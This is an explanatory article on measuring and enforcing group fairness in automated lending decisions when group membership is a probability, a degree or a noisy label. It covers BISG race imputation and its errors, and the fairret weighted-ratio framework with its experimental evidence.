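# Group fairness when the sensitive attribute is continuous, probabilistic, noisy or private

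## Why is group membership often not a category?

Group fairness is a family of standards for judging automated decisions. The standards compare how a system treats different groups of people, such as women and men, and require some rate to be equal between them. The trait that separates the groups, such as race, sex or age, is called the sensitive attribute, and treatment should not improperly depend on it. The usual standards assume that there are few groups and that the person checking knows which group each individual belongs to. Often neither assumption is true. The record may contain an age, a guess based on a surname, an incorrect label, or no information about the attribute.

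### The standard definitions

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on applications for small personal loans. The model's decision f is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The outcome Y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. A is the applicant's true group by whatever standard one has chosen, usually the applicant's own report. Here A is 1 for Black applicants and 0 for everyone else.

Demographic parity requires the bank to approve the same share of both groups:

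P(f = 1 | A = 1) = P(f = 1 | A = 0)

The bar reads "given", so the left-hand side is the approval rate among Black applicants. Equal opportunity makes the same comparison only among people who would repay:

P(f = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1) = P(f = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0)

Predictive parity turns the question round and asks whether an approval means the same thing in both groups, so that approved applicants repay at the same rate:

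P(Y = 1 | f = 1, A = 1) = P(Y = 1 | f = 1, A = 0)

Some invented figures show how these come apart. Suppose 100 Black applicants include 50 who would repay, and the bank approves 40, of whom 36 would repay. Among 100 other applicants 75 would repay, and the bank approves 60, of whom 54 would repay. Equal opportunity holds, since 36 of 50 and 54 of 75 are both 72%. Predictive parity holds too, at 90% on each side. Demographic parity fails, 40% against 60%. (A real bank would have a further problem with equal opportunity, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.)

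Computing any of these rates requires sorting the 200 applicants into two groups. This assumes that every person belongs to exactly one group, so membership can be written as a list with a 1 for that group and a 0 for every other. *FAIRRET* (Buyl, Defrance and De Bie, 2023) calls this assumption "partition fairness".

### Leaving the attribute out

The bank cannot avoid the sorting by hiding race from its model, because that does not equalise results. A model that looks only at signs of ability to repay could still produce the 40 and 60 approvals in the invented figures, because the two groups differ in how many members would repay.

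Other variables can also substitute for the protected trait. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Dwork and colleagues described "redundant encoding", in which a test for some other variable is practically equivalent to a test for the protected trait. Their example is redlining, the refusal of service to whole neighbourhoods. An applicant's address gives a model some information about the applicant's race, but how much is an empirical question. In *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues observed that the strong version of the claim, that models can recover race almost with certainty once they have enough features, was widespread in theory but had little evidence behind it. Even an encoding that is far from perfect can still carry a disparity into the model's decisions.

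A bank with no record of applicants' race cannot find out whether its approval rates differ by race. This is normal in much of American lending. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) cites the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as a law that forbids collecting race while requiring fair treatment across races. Mortgage lenders, by contrast, must report applicants' race, but applicants may decline to give it, and many records stay blank.

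### When there is no known category

Sometimes the sensitive attribute is a quantity, such as age, skin tone or the racial composition of a neighbourhood. Comparing groups by age requires dividing people into age bands, but a cut at 40 separates a 39-year-old from a 41-year-old and puts the 41-year-old in the same group as an 80-year-old.

When race is inferred from other data, the result is a probability. A classifier uses proxies Z, observed variables such as surname and address that stand in for the unobserved group A, to estimate p = P(A = 1 | Z).

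A label that looks like an ordinary category can also contain errors. Census enumerators in the United States recorded race by looking at people until 1950, and many administrative files still hold an official's impression. *Imputing Race* (Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez, 2026) cites evidence that mortgage lenders are more likely to contradict an applicant's self-identification when lender and applicant belong to different racial groups. Such errors can affect most of a small group. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* reports a study of 24 US states and Puerto Rico in which existing datasets misclassified over 80% of people who called themselves American Indian or Alaska Native.

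Privacy also makes data on group membership incomplete and noisy. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have told the company their race. Before using even those answers, LinkedIn randomly changes some of them, with known odds, so that no single answer reveals a member's race.

Finally, people may describe their group membership as a matter of degree. Buyl and colleagues suggest letting individuals state how strongly they identify with a group, for example by entering 0.7 instead of ticking a box.

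### A degree is not a probability

In several of these cases, the dataset contains a number S instead of a category. When S runs from 0 to 1, it is natural to call it soft membership, but that term doesn't distinguish a degree of membership, which describes the person, from a probability, which describes an observer's uncertainty about the person. Someone with a probability of 0.5 may be wholly in the group or wholly outside it.

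The difference matters a great deal if, for example, a bank has 1,000 applicants, all with S = 0.5, and approves 500 of them.

Suppose first that S measures degree of belonging, and each applicant has declared that they half belong to the group. Since they all belong to the same degree, this cannot explain why some were approved and others refused, and there is no disparity by degree of belonging left to investigate.

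Now suppose that S is a well-founded probability. About 500 of the applicants are Black and about 500 are not, but the bank does not know which. It may have approved 250 from each group, or it may have approved every applicant who is not Black and refused every applicant who is, which is the largest possible disparity. In both cases, the bank's file contains the same column of 0.5s and the same column of decisions, so any statistic that uses only those two columns has the same value.

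The probability that an applicant belongs to a group also depends on what the lender knows, whereas a declared degree of belonging does not. If the bank learns an applicant's first name, its probability may move from 0.5 to 0.9 although the applicant has not changed. Two lenders with different data can hold different probabilities for the same person without either having made a mistake.

When S is a degree, a fairness definition can reasonably concern S itself and how decisions vary with it. When S is a probability, the definition still concerns A, and S is evidence about A. The same is true when S is a label with errors or a randomised label, since a recorded 1 with a known error rate is also only evidence about A. Some cases are mixed, such as skin tone read from a photograph, which is a real quantity that the camera measures with error.

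Buyl and colleagues use a single variable, S, for age, self-description and probabilities of group membership, and their formula counts people in proportion to S. A third-party classifier's probability that someone is a woman can therefore be used as that person's "woman-ness". Using one formula for all three is convenient for software, but it leaves open whether a result about S is also a result about women.

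### How BISG turns a name and an address into a probability

In the United States, probabilities for race most often come from Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which health researchers introduced in 2009. It needs two public Census Bureau tables: the racial make-up of people with each common surname, and the racial make-up of each small area, such as a census tract.

Write n for the surname and g for the location, so that Z is the pair (n, g). The surname table gives P(A = r | n), the share of people called n who belong to group r. To bring in the address one would like to know how likely a person of group r *with that surname* is to live at g, and no public table contains that. BISG therefore assumes that surname and location are independent given race. Among people of the same race, on this assumption, the surname carries no information about where they live, and P(g | A = r,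 n) shrinks to P(g | A = r). Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

P(A = r | n, g) = P(A = r | n) × P(g | A = r) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all groups)

The area table lists P(A = r | g), the make-up of the tract. Dividing it by the group's share of the national population, P(A = r), gives a quantity proportional to P(g | A = r). Without this division, the group's national share would count twice, because the surname share and the tract share both reflect it.

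The following worked example uses invented figures and only two groups, where real applications use five or six.

| | Black | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Share of national population | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Share among people with this surname | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Share among residents of this tract | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Surname share × tract share ÷ national share | 2.00 | 0.27 |
| Resulting probability | 0.88 | 0.12 |

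The last line divides each product by their sum, 2.27. Neither clue is strong alone, at 0.40 and 0.60, but both are far above the national 0.12, and together they give p = 0.88. If the same applicant lived in a tract where 4% of residents are Black, the products would be 0.13 and 0.65, and p would fall to 0.17. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024) includes a similar mock case, in which someone called Washington with a Puerto Rican postal code is estimated to be 90.5% likely to be Hispanic and 8.4% likely to be Black.

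McCartan and colleagues show that BISG returns exactly the right probabilities if the independence assumption holds and the census tables describe the population under study. Neither condition fully holds. The census undercounts some minorities, people move after it, and a bank's applicants are not a cross-section of the country. The independence assumption is weakened by the use of broad racial categories. Greengard and Gelman (2023) note in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* that Korean surnames are common in Fort Lee, New Jersey, while across the river in Manhattan an Asian surname is much more likely to be Chinese. "Asian" covers both groups, so even when race is known, a surname still helps predict where someone lives.

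Greengard and Gelman measured the error caused by BISG's independence assumption. They built BISG's tables from the same voter files they tested it on, which removed any mismatch between the census and the population and left the assumption as the only possible source of error. In Florida, this version still underestimated the number of Hispanic voters in 88% of counties, and by at least a quarter in nearly half of all counties. It underestimated the number of Asian and Pacific Islander voters in 90% of counties. Because the errors are mostly in the same direction, they do not cancel out when counties are added together.

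### Calibration

Probabilities are calibrated when they match the frequency of what they predict. If BISG is calibrated, 70% of the people it assigns a 0.7 chance of being Black are Black, and the same holds for every other value v: P(A = 1 | p = v) = v. Summing calibrated probabilities over a large population therefore gives about the right number of group members.

Calibration does not guarantee that probabilities are useful. If 12% of Americans are Black, a method that gave every American p = 0.12 would be calibrated, but the bank could not use it to tell who is more likely to be Black. Probabilities that are calibrated for a whole state can also be too high in one town and too low in the next, or wrong for loan applicants as a group.

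Most of the evidence comes from a few southern states where voters state their race when they register. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) tested standard BISG on a million registered voters in Florida and another million in North Carolina. The predictions were well calibrated for Black voters. On average, the predicted probability differed from the observed share by roughly 0.03 in North Carolina and by no more than about 0.02 in Florida. Calibration was visibly worse for Hispanic and Asian voters.

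Much of this accuracy is lost when an analyst replaces the probabilities with labels. Chasalow and colleagues assigned each voter in the Florida file to the most likely group, then counted the voters in each group. This made the White share 5.8 percentage points too high and the Black share 2.2 points too low. When they averaged the probabilities instead, the White share was 1.4 points too low and the Black share 0.8 points too low. A voter with a 0.4 chance of being Black adds 0.4 of a person to the Black total under averaging, but adds nothing under counting if another group is more likely.

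### Where BISG goes wrong

Argyle and Barber (2024), in *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, ran BISG on the 2018 voter files of the same two states, with party registration as an extra input, and gave each voter the most likely label. The overall error rate was about 15%, but the share of voters misclassified varied widely between groups.

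| Voters' own report | Missed in Florida | Missed in North Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| White | 6.7% | 6.9% |
| Black | 33.5% | 34.1% |
| Hispanic | 15.1% | 23.7% |
| Asian | 47.5% | 34.0% |
| Other | 99.7% | 99.4% |

Most of these mistakes assign people to the majority group. Argyle and Barber found that BISG labelled as White 24.7% of the non-White voters in Florida and 31.6% in North Carolina. Chalavadi, Leitch and Pastor (2025), in *STRATA*, found 28.0% in a test that added Georgia. They work for a company with a rival method, and had to retract an earlier figure of 41.8% that came from a different dataset, but the corrected figure is between Argyle and Barber's two.

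*Trends in medical debt in the United States*, which used BISG on credit-bureau records, quotes concordance of 0.93 to 0.95 for the four largest groups. Concordance is the chance that a random member of a group receives a higher probability of belonging to it than a random non-member. It measures only ranking, and a method can rank people well while still giving a third of Black voters probabilities too low for them to be labeled correctly.

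Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez tested BISG and several competing methods on 267,212 small-business loans from the pandemic-era Paycheck Protection Program, whose borrowers had reported their own race. Every method counted too many White owners and too few Black ones. Part of this error probably comes from the test, which gave each borrower a single label and had only business postal codes for location. More elaborate methods were not reliably more accurate. Surname alone identified Hispanic and Asian borrowers better than surname and location together.

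The errors also vary with income. In Argyle and Barber's data, BISG mislabelled nearly all Black voters in the wealthiest tracts and about half in tracts where median income was between $50,000 and $60,000. They attribute this to surnames such as Johnson and Brown, which Black and White Americans share. Because these surnames reveal little about race, BISG relies more on the neighbourhood and mislabels people whose race differs from that of most of their neighbours. The drop from 0.88 to 0.17 in the worked example above shows the same effect. This is awkward for a bank because income is related to both approval and the error.

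Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, attribute much of the income pattern to surnames missing from the census table. The 2020 table covers 156,620 surnames, each with at least 100 bearers, and omits about 10% of the population. For an unlisted surname, BISG substitutes the national average, so its estimate depends only on the tract's make-up. This happens to 16 to 18% of Asian voters and 10 to 12% of Hispanic voters, compared with 6 to 11% of White voters. When Dasanaike and Imai used a neural network to estimate race from the spelling of unlisted surnames, accuracy rose and the income pattern weakened considerably. However, they showed this for voters with unlisted surnames, and Johnson and Brown are listed, so the result does not rule out Argyle and Barber's explanation.

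BISG classifies people in small and mixed groups least accurately. The "Other" row in the table, where BISG missed almost everyone, covers voters outside the four larger categories. Hardly any surnames or neighbourhoods belong mainly to such people, which is presumably why their category so rarely gets the highest probability. *Racial and ethnic disparities in workers' compensation claims rates* omits its results for American Indian and Alaska Native workers and for multiracial workers, on the ground that BISG's estimates for them are less robust. The difference between degree and probability matters again for multiracial people. A BISG output of 0.5 Black and 0.5 White means that the person is equally likely to report either category, not that they have one Black and one White parent. BISG has a separate probability for people who report more than one category.

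Marriage is another source of error because women change their surnames far more often than men do, and after a marriage between people of different races the new name suggests the husband's group. Argyle and Barber found minority women especially hard to classify. *Ethnicity estimation using family naming practices* reports a British test of Onomap, a classifier that infers ethnicity from first names and surnames. Its results were consistently better for men than for women, and in most ethnic groups the gap appeared only after the age of 20, which fits with women changing their surnames at marriage.

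## How can group fairness be written when membership is a number?

With ordinary labels, a group's approval rate is a ratio of two averages. Let S be 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, and let E stand for the average over all applicants. Then

P(f = 1 | S = 1) = E[S f] ÷ E[S]

The product S f equals 1 only for a member whom the bank approves, so E[S f] is the share of applicants who are approved members. E[S] is the share who are members, so E[S f] / E[S] is the approval rate among members.

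The left-hand side makes sense only if some people have S exactly equal to 1, while the right-hand side requires only a value of S for each person and a nonzero average. Buyl and colleagues therefore use the right-hand side as the definition and insert whatever values of S the dataset contains, so each person counts towards the group in proportion to S.

Suppose a bank has five applicants:

| Applicant | Membership S | Approved f | Would repay Y |
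|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 1 | 1 |

The memberships add up to 2.5, so the group counts as 2.5 people. Approved applicants 2, 4 and 5 have memberships of 0.8, 0.2 and 0, which add up to 1.0. The group's weighted approval rate is therefore 1.0 ÷ 2.5, or 40%. This is below the bank's overall rate of 60%, since it approved three of its five applicants.

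The arithmetic is the same for age, though the result is harder to picture. A 60-year-old counts twice as much as a 30-year-old, so the weighted rate reflects decisions about older applicants more than decisions about younger ones. When S is a probability, analysts also use the weighted rate to estimate the approval rate in the true group. The accuracy of that estimate depends on assumptions that are not in the formula.

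### One ratio for many standards

The other standards are also ratios. Write N for whatever a standard counts in its numerator and D for whatever it counts in its denominator. The weighted value for the group is

γ = E[S N] ÷ E[S D]

and the overall value, which ignores S, is γ̄ = E[N] ÷ E[D]. The last two columns give both values for the five applicants.

| Standard | N | D | γ | γ̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
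| Demographic parity | f | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Equal opportunity | f Y | Y | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Predictive parity | f Y | f | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Treatment equality | (1 − f) Y | f (1 − Y) | 5.0 | 1.0 |

Treatment equality holds when each group has the same ratio of wrongful refusals (people refused who would have repaid) to wrongful approvals (people approved who would not have repaid). In the earlier example of 200 loan applicants, the bank wrongly refused 14 Black applicants and wrongly approved 4. Among the other applicants, it wrongly refused 21 and wrongly approved 6. Both ratios are 3.5, so treatment equality held even though demographic parity failed.

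Buyl and colleagues call these statistics linear-fractional. The decision f may appear in both the numerator N and the denominator D, but only multiplied by quantities that do not depend on f or S. To add a standard to Buyl and colleagues' software library, also called fairret, a programmer must supply four functions: the part of N without f, the part of N that multiplies f, and the same two for D. They list eight standards, including equal false positive rates and equal accuracy.

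In demographic parity and equal opportunity, D does not contain f. Buyl and colleagues call statistics with this property linear, and they are much easier to work with.

### Why the comparison is with the overall value

Fairness usually means that one group's rate equals another's. The weighted definition instead requires the group's value, γ, to equal the value for everyone, γ̄.

For ordinary groups that cover the whole population without overlapping, requiring all groups to have the same value is equivalent to requiring each group to match the overall value. This is because the overall value is the average of the group values, weighted by each group's share of D. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025), which cuts skin tone into bands, also compares each band's rate with the overall rate.

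When age is the only sensitive attribute, there is one column of numbers and no second group to compare it with, but one can still compare the weighted value for S with the overall value, γ̄. For memberships between 0 and 1, also comparing S with its complement, 1 − S, adds no requirement, because if the weighted value for S equals γ̄, the value for 1 − S does too. In the example, the complement's weighted approval rate is 80%.

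The requirement also holds whenever everyone has the same S, so the bank with 1,000 applicants at 0.5 would pass no matter which of them it approved.

### Zero covariance

For demographic parity, the requirement is E[S f] ÷ E[S] = E[f]. Multiplying both sides by E[S] and moving everything to the left gives

E[S f] − E[S] E[f] = 0

The left-hand side is the covariance of S and f, which measures how much the two vary together linearly. Weighted demographic parity therefore holds exactly when Cov(S, f) = 0. For the five applicants, the covariance is 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.1, so approval becomes less common as membership rises.

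This form is older than the general ratio. *Optimal Transport of Classifiers to Fairness* (Buyl and De Bie, 2022) wrote demographic parity as zero covariance between a model's scores and each sensitive column, and noted that a column could hold a continuous attribute such as age. It warned that this condition can miss a non-linear dependence on such an attribute. Its framework left out standards such as predictive parity, whose denominator depends on the decisions.

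The ratio standards obey a similar condition. Start from E[S N] ÷ E[S D] = γ̄ and multiply out:

E[S (N − γ̄ D)] = 0

By the definition of γ̄, the average of N − γ̄ D is zero. When one of two variables has an average of zero, the average of their product is their covariance, so the condition is

Cov(S, N − γ̄ D) = 0

Buyl and colleagues give a stricter condition, that S has zero covariance with N and with D separately, and note that it is sufficient but not necessary for most standards. The bank in the earlier example fails this condition even though equal opportunity held at 72% in both groups. With S = 1 for Black applicants, S has a covariance of −0.045 with N, because fewer Black applicants both received a loan and would repay it, and of −0.0625 with D, because fewer would repay. The bank still meets the exact condition, which requires only that the covariance with N be γ̄ times the covariance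 with D, because 0.72 × −0.0625 = −0.045.

Rearranging once more gives a version that is easier to read:

E[S N] ÷ E[N] = E[S D] ÷ E[D]

The left side is the average of S over the people counted in N, and the right side is the average of S over those counted in D. If S is age, each of the four standards compares two average ages.

| Standard | Who must have the same average age |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Approved applicants and all applicants |
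| Equal opportunity | Approved applicants who would repay and all applicants who would repay |
| Predictive parity | Approved applicants who would repay and all approved applicants |
| Treatment equality | Wrongly refused applicants and wrongly approved applicants |

Requiring equal averages is a fairly weak condition. If the bank had approved applicants 2, 3 and 4, the weighted rate would have been 1.5 ÷ 2.5 = 60%, the same as the overall rate, even though the bank would have refused the people at both ends of the scale.

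When there are several sensitive attributes, each gets its own column and its own condition. A model must satisfy the conditions for race, sex and age at once, but none of them constrains how it treats a combined group such as older Black women.

### Building the condition into training

Training makes small changes to a model's parameters to reduce its prediction error. Yes-or-no decisions are hard to use in training because a tiny change in a parameter usually changes none of them. Buyl and colleagues therefore apply the formulas to the model's score h, a number between 0 and 1, and treat it as the probability of approval. If the bank approved each applicant at random with probability h, equal weighted scores would mean equal approval rates on average.

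Banks normally approve applicants whose scores exceed a cut-off, so equal average scores don't guarantee equal approval rates. Suppose half of one group scores 0.9 and half 0.3, while everyone in another group scores 0.6. Both groups average 0.6, but a cut-off of 0.5 approves half of the first group and all of the second. A steeper score function, which pushes most scores close to 0 or 1, narrows the gap between average scores and approval rates but provides less gradient information for training.

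For demographic parity the condition on the scores is linear. Write Sᵢ and hᵢ for the values of applicant i, and S̄ for the average membership. Then

Σ (Sᵢ − S̄) hᵢ = 0

The multipliers are known before training starts. Any weighted average of two sets of scores that satisfy the equation also satisfies it, so the fair sets of scores form a convex set, which optimisation software handles well. The same is true of equal opportunity.

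Predictive parity is harder because its overall value γ̄ changes whenever the scores change, and the condition multiplies one unknown by another. Buyl and colleagues replace γ̄ with a fixed number c and require E[S (N − c D)] = 0, which is linear again. This restricts the model more than fairness requires, since any common value would have been fair but the model must now reach c. Their software sets c to the current model's overall value and updates it during training, but they have no proof that this converges.

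The choice of c can matter a lot. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) studies a related standard, sufficiency, which requires an approval to mean the same thing in every group, and a refusal likewise. Even when group membership is known, the only usable common values are those that every group can reach, and there may be none.

Linear conditions do not make the whole problem easy if the model is a neural network, whose scores depend on its parameters in complicated ways. Buyl and colleagues therefore do not impose the conditions strictly. They add a penalty, so that training minimises

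prediction error + λ × unfairness

where λ sets how much weight fairness receives. They call such a penalty a fairret and offer two families.

**Violation penalties** use the relative gap |γ ÷ γ̄ − 1|, which is 0.33 for demographic parity among the five applicants. Dividing by γ̄ stops the model from shrinking the gap by lowering everyone's scores. With several attributes, one version uses the norm of the gaps, and another, SmoothMax, uses a smooth approximation of the largest gap. For demographic parity, the penalty pushes the scores of people with the same membership S equally.

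For age, the size of this penalty depends on where the scale begins. The relative gap for demographic parity equals |Cov(S, f)| ÷ (E[S] E[f]). Counting age from 18 instead of from birth does not change the covariance but might reduce E[S] from 40 to 22, which makes the gap 1.8 times as large. The condition for perfect fairness stays the same, but age then has more weight in the penalty relative to race or sex.

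A **projection penalty** is the distance between the model's scores and the closest set of scores that satisfies the linear conditions. The software alternates between finding these nearest fair scores with the model fixed and moving the model towards them with the fair scores fixed. Ten optimisation steps per projection were enough in the experiments. The distance can be measured with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which also underlies the usual prediction error, so the two terms of the objective are then of the same kind. Unlike a violation penalty, a projection treats people with the same S differently according to their scores.

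The projection requires the weighted value of the new scores to equal the *old* overall value. This also fixes the new overall value when ordinary groups cover everyone, but not when the only constraint is a single continuous column such as age. In that case, the projection can raise older applicants' scores and so raise the overall average, which makes its target slightly unfair. The penalty is still zero only for a fair model. Adding a column in which everyone has S = 1 would fix the new overall value.

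Both families calculate their averages on batches of training data, and small batches exaggerate unfairness because some groups hardly appear in them. Buyl and colleagues found that batches of about 1,024 people gave nearly the same penalty as a full test set of 39,133, and used 4,096 to be safe.

### The fairret experiments

Buyl and colleagues tested the penalties on four datasets: telephone marketing by a Portuguese bank, credit-card defaults in Taiwan, law school admissions, and American census records for predicting whether income exceeds $50,000. Each dataset had two to four sensitive attributes, including age in all but the law school data. The model was a neural network that did not receive the sensitive attributes as inputs. They repeated each run with ten random training-test splits (five, according to an appendix) and tried a range of values for λ.

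The comparison methods were three existing penalties meant to make scores independent of a sensitive attribute, and a model with no fairness penalty. AUROC measured predictive quality. It is the concordance described above, applied to outcomes instead of group membership.

For demographic parity and equal opportunity, both kinds of fairret greatly reduced the unfairness of the scores with little loss of AUROC, and the KL projection did better than SmoothMax. The existing penalties did worse, but they were at a disadvantage because their software accepts only one categorical attribute, while the test counted violations on all of them. When Buyl and colleagues repeated the comparison with a single attribute, the fairrets still did better.

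Results were poor for predictive parity and treatment equality. SmoothMax never made the violation worse, but its improvements were small and uneven. The KL projection, the best method for the linear standards, worsened both fairness and AUROC in most cases. Overfitting partly explains these results, since SmoothMax reduced violations more consistently on the training data than on the test data.

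These results are weaker evidence for the weighted definition than they may seem. The reported violation is the largest across all the attributes, so it does not show how well the method handled age. No dataset had a probability or a declared degree of belonging as its S. Buyl and De Bie (2022) isolated age better by training separate models for age in years and for age split into two groups. For demographic parity, their method and a simple covariance penalty achieved similar trade-offs between fairness and predictive quality. However, they measured unfairness by correlation, which can only confirm that the linear association fell.

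### Follow-ups

*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024), a later paper by the same group, tested the gap between fairness in scores and fairness in decisions by comparing ten fairness methods, including two fairrets. In a task of predicting public health insurance coverage, the KL projection kept its AUROC at 81.2% under every limit set on the unfairness of scores. But after a cut-off turned the scores into decisions, no run of this method brought the demographic parity violation across several attributes below 0.30, while methods that work directly on decisions did. For a bank that uses a cut-off, this gap matters more than the small loss in AUROC.

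Defrance and colleagues converted age into two groups because many competing methods could not use a number, so their benchmark did not test continuous membership either. *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025) documents fairret as accepting numerical attributes but adds that "linear behavior is expected".

Others question using any penalty, because λ has no natural unit, whereas a constraint can state the largest gap that the bank will accept. In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) compared a fairret with four constrained training methods on income data from Oklahoma, with race reduced to two groups. The fairret model had a small fairness violation that grew during training. On test data, its error rate was 21.1%, against 20.9% with no fairness measure, and it barely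 reduced the difference in positive rates. The constrained method with the best compromise reduced that difference somewhat more, with an error rate of 22.3%. The comparison is slightly imperfect because the fairret aimed at equal accuracy and the constraints at equal average loss. Kliachkin and colleagues also acknowledge that no existing algorithm is guaranteed to solve the constrained problem for neural networks.

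A third option is to make the projection part of the model. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) adds a final layer that moves the network's outputs to the nearest values for which two groups' averages differ by at most 0.05. *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* (2026) applies the covariance idea to clustering. Both papers use 0/1 membership, as did the Oklahoma test, so the evidence on fractional membership has hardly grown since 2022.

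There has been more progress on predictive parity. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, also fix the common value to make the problem linear, but they try a grid of values and keep the best. They prove that a full search finds the optimum. They then adjust an existing model's decisions using a separate cut-off for each group and some randomisation. On census income data with five groups, they aimed to keep the gaps in demographic parity, equal opportunity, false positive rates and predictive parity all at or below 0.05. The predictive parity gap fell from 0.23 to 0.07, within the margin of error of the target, and accuracy fell from 79% to 69%.

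An idealised method that optimised directly on the test data also reached only 69% accuracy, so most of the loss of accuracy came from combining the standards and very little from the algorithm. Enforcing demographic parity alone lowered accuracy by about one point but widened the predictive parity gap to 0.35. Fairret's poor results on predictive parity may therefore be partly due to its single moving value of c, though Jiang and Dobriban did not test predictive parity on its own. Their method also requires each applicant's group to choose the cut-off, so a bank that has only a probability of group membership cannot use it.

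## Which properties does the weighted definition keep, and which does it lose?

Very few experiments so far have used fractional memberships, so the case for the weighted definition is mainly mathematical. A model that treats people equally at every value of S always satisfies the definition, but so do many models that treat them very unequally. Most of these gaps can be repaired, but the repairs usually reduce accuracy or require more computing time or data.

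### Properties that carry over

Suppose a model meets a standard at every value of S. This means that there is some number c for which

E[N | S = s] = c × E[D | S = s]

at every value s. For demographic parity and age, c is the approval rate that applicants of every age share. Multiplying both sides by s and averaging over everyone gives E[S N] = c E[S D], so γ = c. Averaging without the multiplication gives γ̄ = c, so the two values match. Apart from sampling error, then, a gap between γ and γ̄ proves that the standard fails at some value of S. The absence of a gap proves much less, because in general the argument does not work in reverse.

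For 0/1 labels, the weighted definition does imply the usual one. If the group's ordinary rate equals the overall rate, non-members must have the same rate too.

With three or more groups, each needs its own 0/1 column. Numbering the groups 1, 2 and 3 does not work, because covariance treats the numbers as quantities. If three groups of equal size have approval rates of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, the covariance is zero when the group with the 0.8 rate is number 2 and positive when it is number 3. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) avoids this by using a separate 0/1 variable for each pair of groups.

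The definition holds when everyone has the same S, because the constant cancels out of γ. Buyl and colleagues consider this desirable because a constant column contains no information about any individual and so cannot be grounds for discrimination. E[S] also cancels when S has zero covariance with both N and D, since then E[S N] = E[S] E[N] and E[S D] = E[S] E[D].

The condition is linear in f for demographic parity and equal opportunity, so a bank could toss a coin for each applicant to choose between two fair policies, and the mixture would be fair on average. This is not true of predictive parity, even with ordinary groups. Suppose one policy approves 90 women and 10 men, and 90% of each group would repay. Another approves 10 women and 90 men, and 50% of each group would repay. With the coin toss, the bank approves on average 50 women, of whom 43 would repay, and 50 men, of whom 27 would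 repay.

### Comparing groups with each other

As explained above, ordinary groups have equal rates exactly when each group's rate matches the overall rate. This also holds for fractional memberships if each person's memberships add up to one. Suppose every group k has the same value c, so that E[Sₖ N] = c E[Sₖ D]. Summing over the groups gives E[N] = c E[D], so the overall value is also c.

Each person's BISG probabilities add up to one, but the weights in other data may not. An analyst might have columns for Black and Hispanic applicants but none for everyone else. If the bank approves 40% of both groups and 70% of the remaining applicants, the two groups have equal approval rates, but the overall rate is higher, so the bank fails the weighted definition. Self-descriptions can have the same problem if people may enter 0.7 for two groups.

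### Non-linear effects

Suppose a bank has equal numbers of applicants aged 20, 40 and 60, and approves 20%, 80% and 20% of them. The overall approval rate is 40%. The age-weighted rate is

(20 × 0.2 + 40 × 0.8 + 60 × 0.2) ÷ (20 + 40 + 60) = 48 ÷ 120 = 0.4

The bank passes exactly, although a 40-year-old is four times as likely to get a loan as a 20-year-old or a 60-year-old.

Full demographic parity for every age from 18 to 80 requires 63 approval rates to be equal, which takes 62 equations, while the weighted definition imposes only one. With two groups, full parity also takes one equation, so the weighted definition loses nothing.

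Buyl and colleagues give the example of gender recorded in two columns, "man-ness" and "woman-ness", where some non-binary people might enter 50% in each. The weighted definition gives such a person half the influence of someone who enters 100%, and it does not detect discrimination aimed specifically at people with intermediate values.

A bank can satisfy the weighted definition while refusing every non-binary applicant. Suppose it has 450 male applicants, 450 female applicants and 100 non-binary applicants who enter 50% in each column. It approves 60% of the men, 60% of the women and none of the non-binary applicants. The woman-ness column adds up to 500 people and 270 approvals, a rate of 54%. The man-ness column gives the same rate, which is also the overall rate, so the bank passes. With 500 women and 400 men, the two rates would be 54.5% and 53.3%, a relative violation of only about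 1%.

One repair is to add columns that are non-linear functions of S. With a column for S², the bank in the age example fails, because the approval rate weighted by squared age is 0.37 instead of 0.40. For three ages, meeting the definition for both S and S² guarantees equal approval rates. In general, k distinct values require powers up to k − 1. Squaring woman-ness also reveals the disparity in the gender example, but a separate column for non-binary applicants is easier to interpret, since their approval rate of 0% can be compared with the overall 54%.

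*Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML* (Giuliani, Misino and Lombardi, 2023) builds a fairness measure from such columns and tests it with powers up to the fifth. One task was to predict violent crime rates in American communities, with the percentage of Black residents as the sensitive attribute. The target was to reduce the measure to 20% of a reference value from the original data. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, explained 63% of the variation in held-out data without the constraint and 46% with it. The fairness measure was 24% of the reference value on training data but 69% on held-out data, with wide variation between runs. With a two-category version of the attribute, which needs only the linear term, the constrained model explained 52% of the variation, and the measure was 28% on held-out data. The extra powers therefore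 made the constraint reduce predictive accuracy more and made the target harder to meet on new data. High powers also cause numerical problems because the values become very large (60 to the fifth power is about 778 million).

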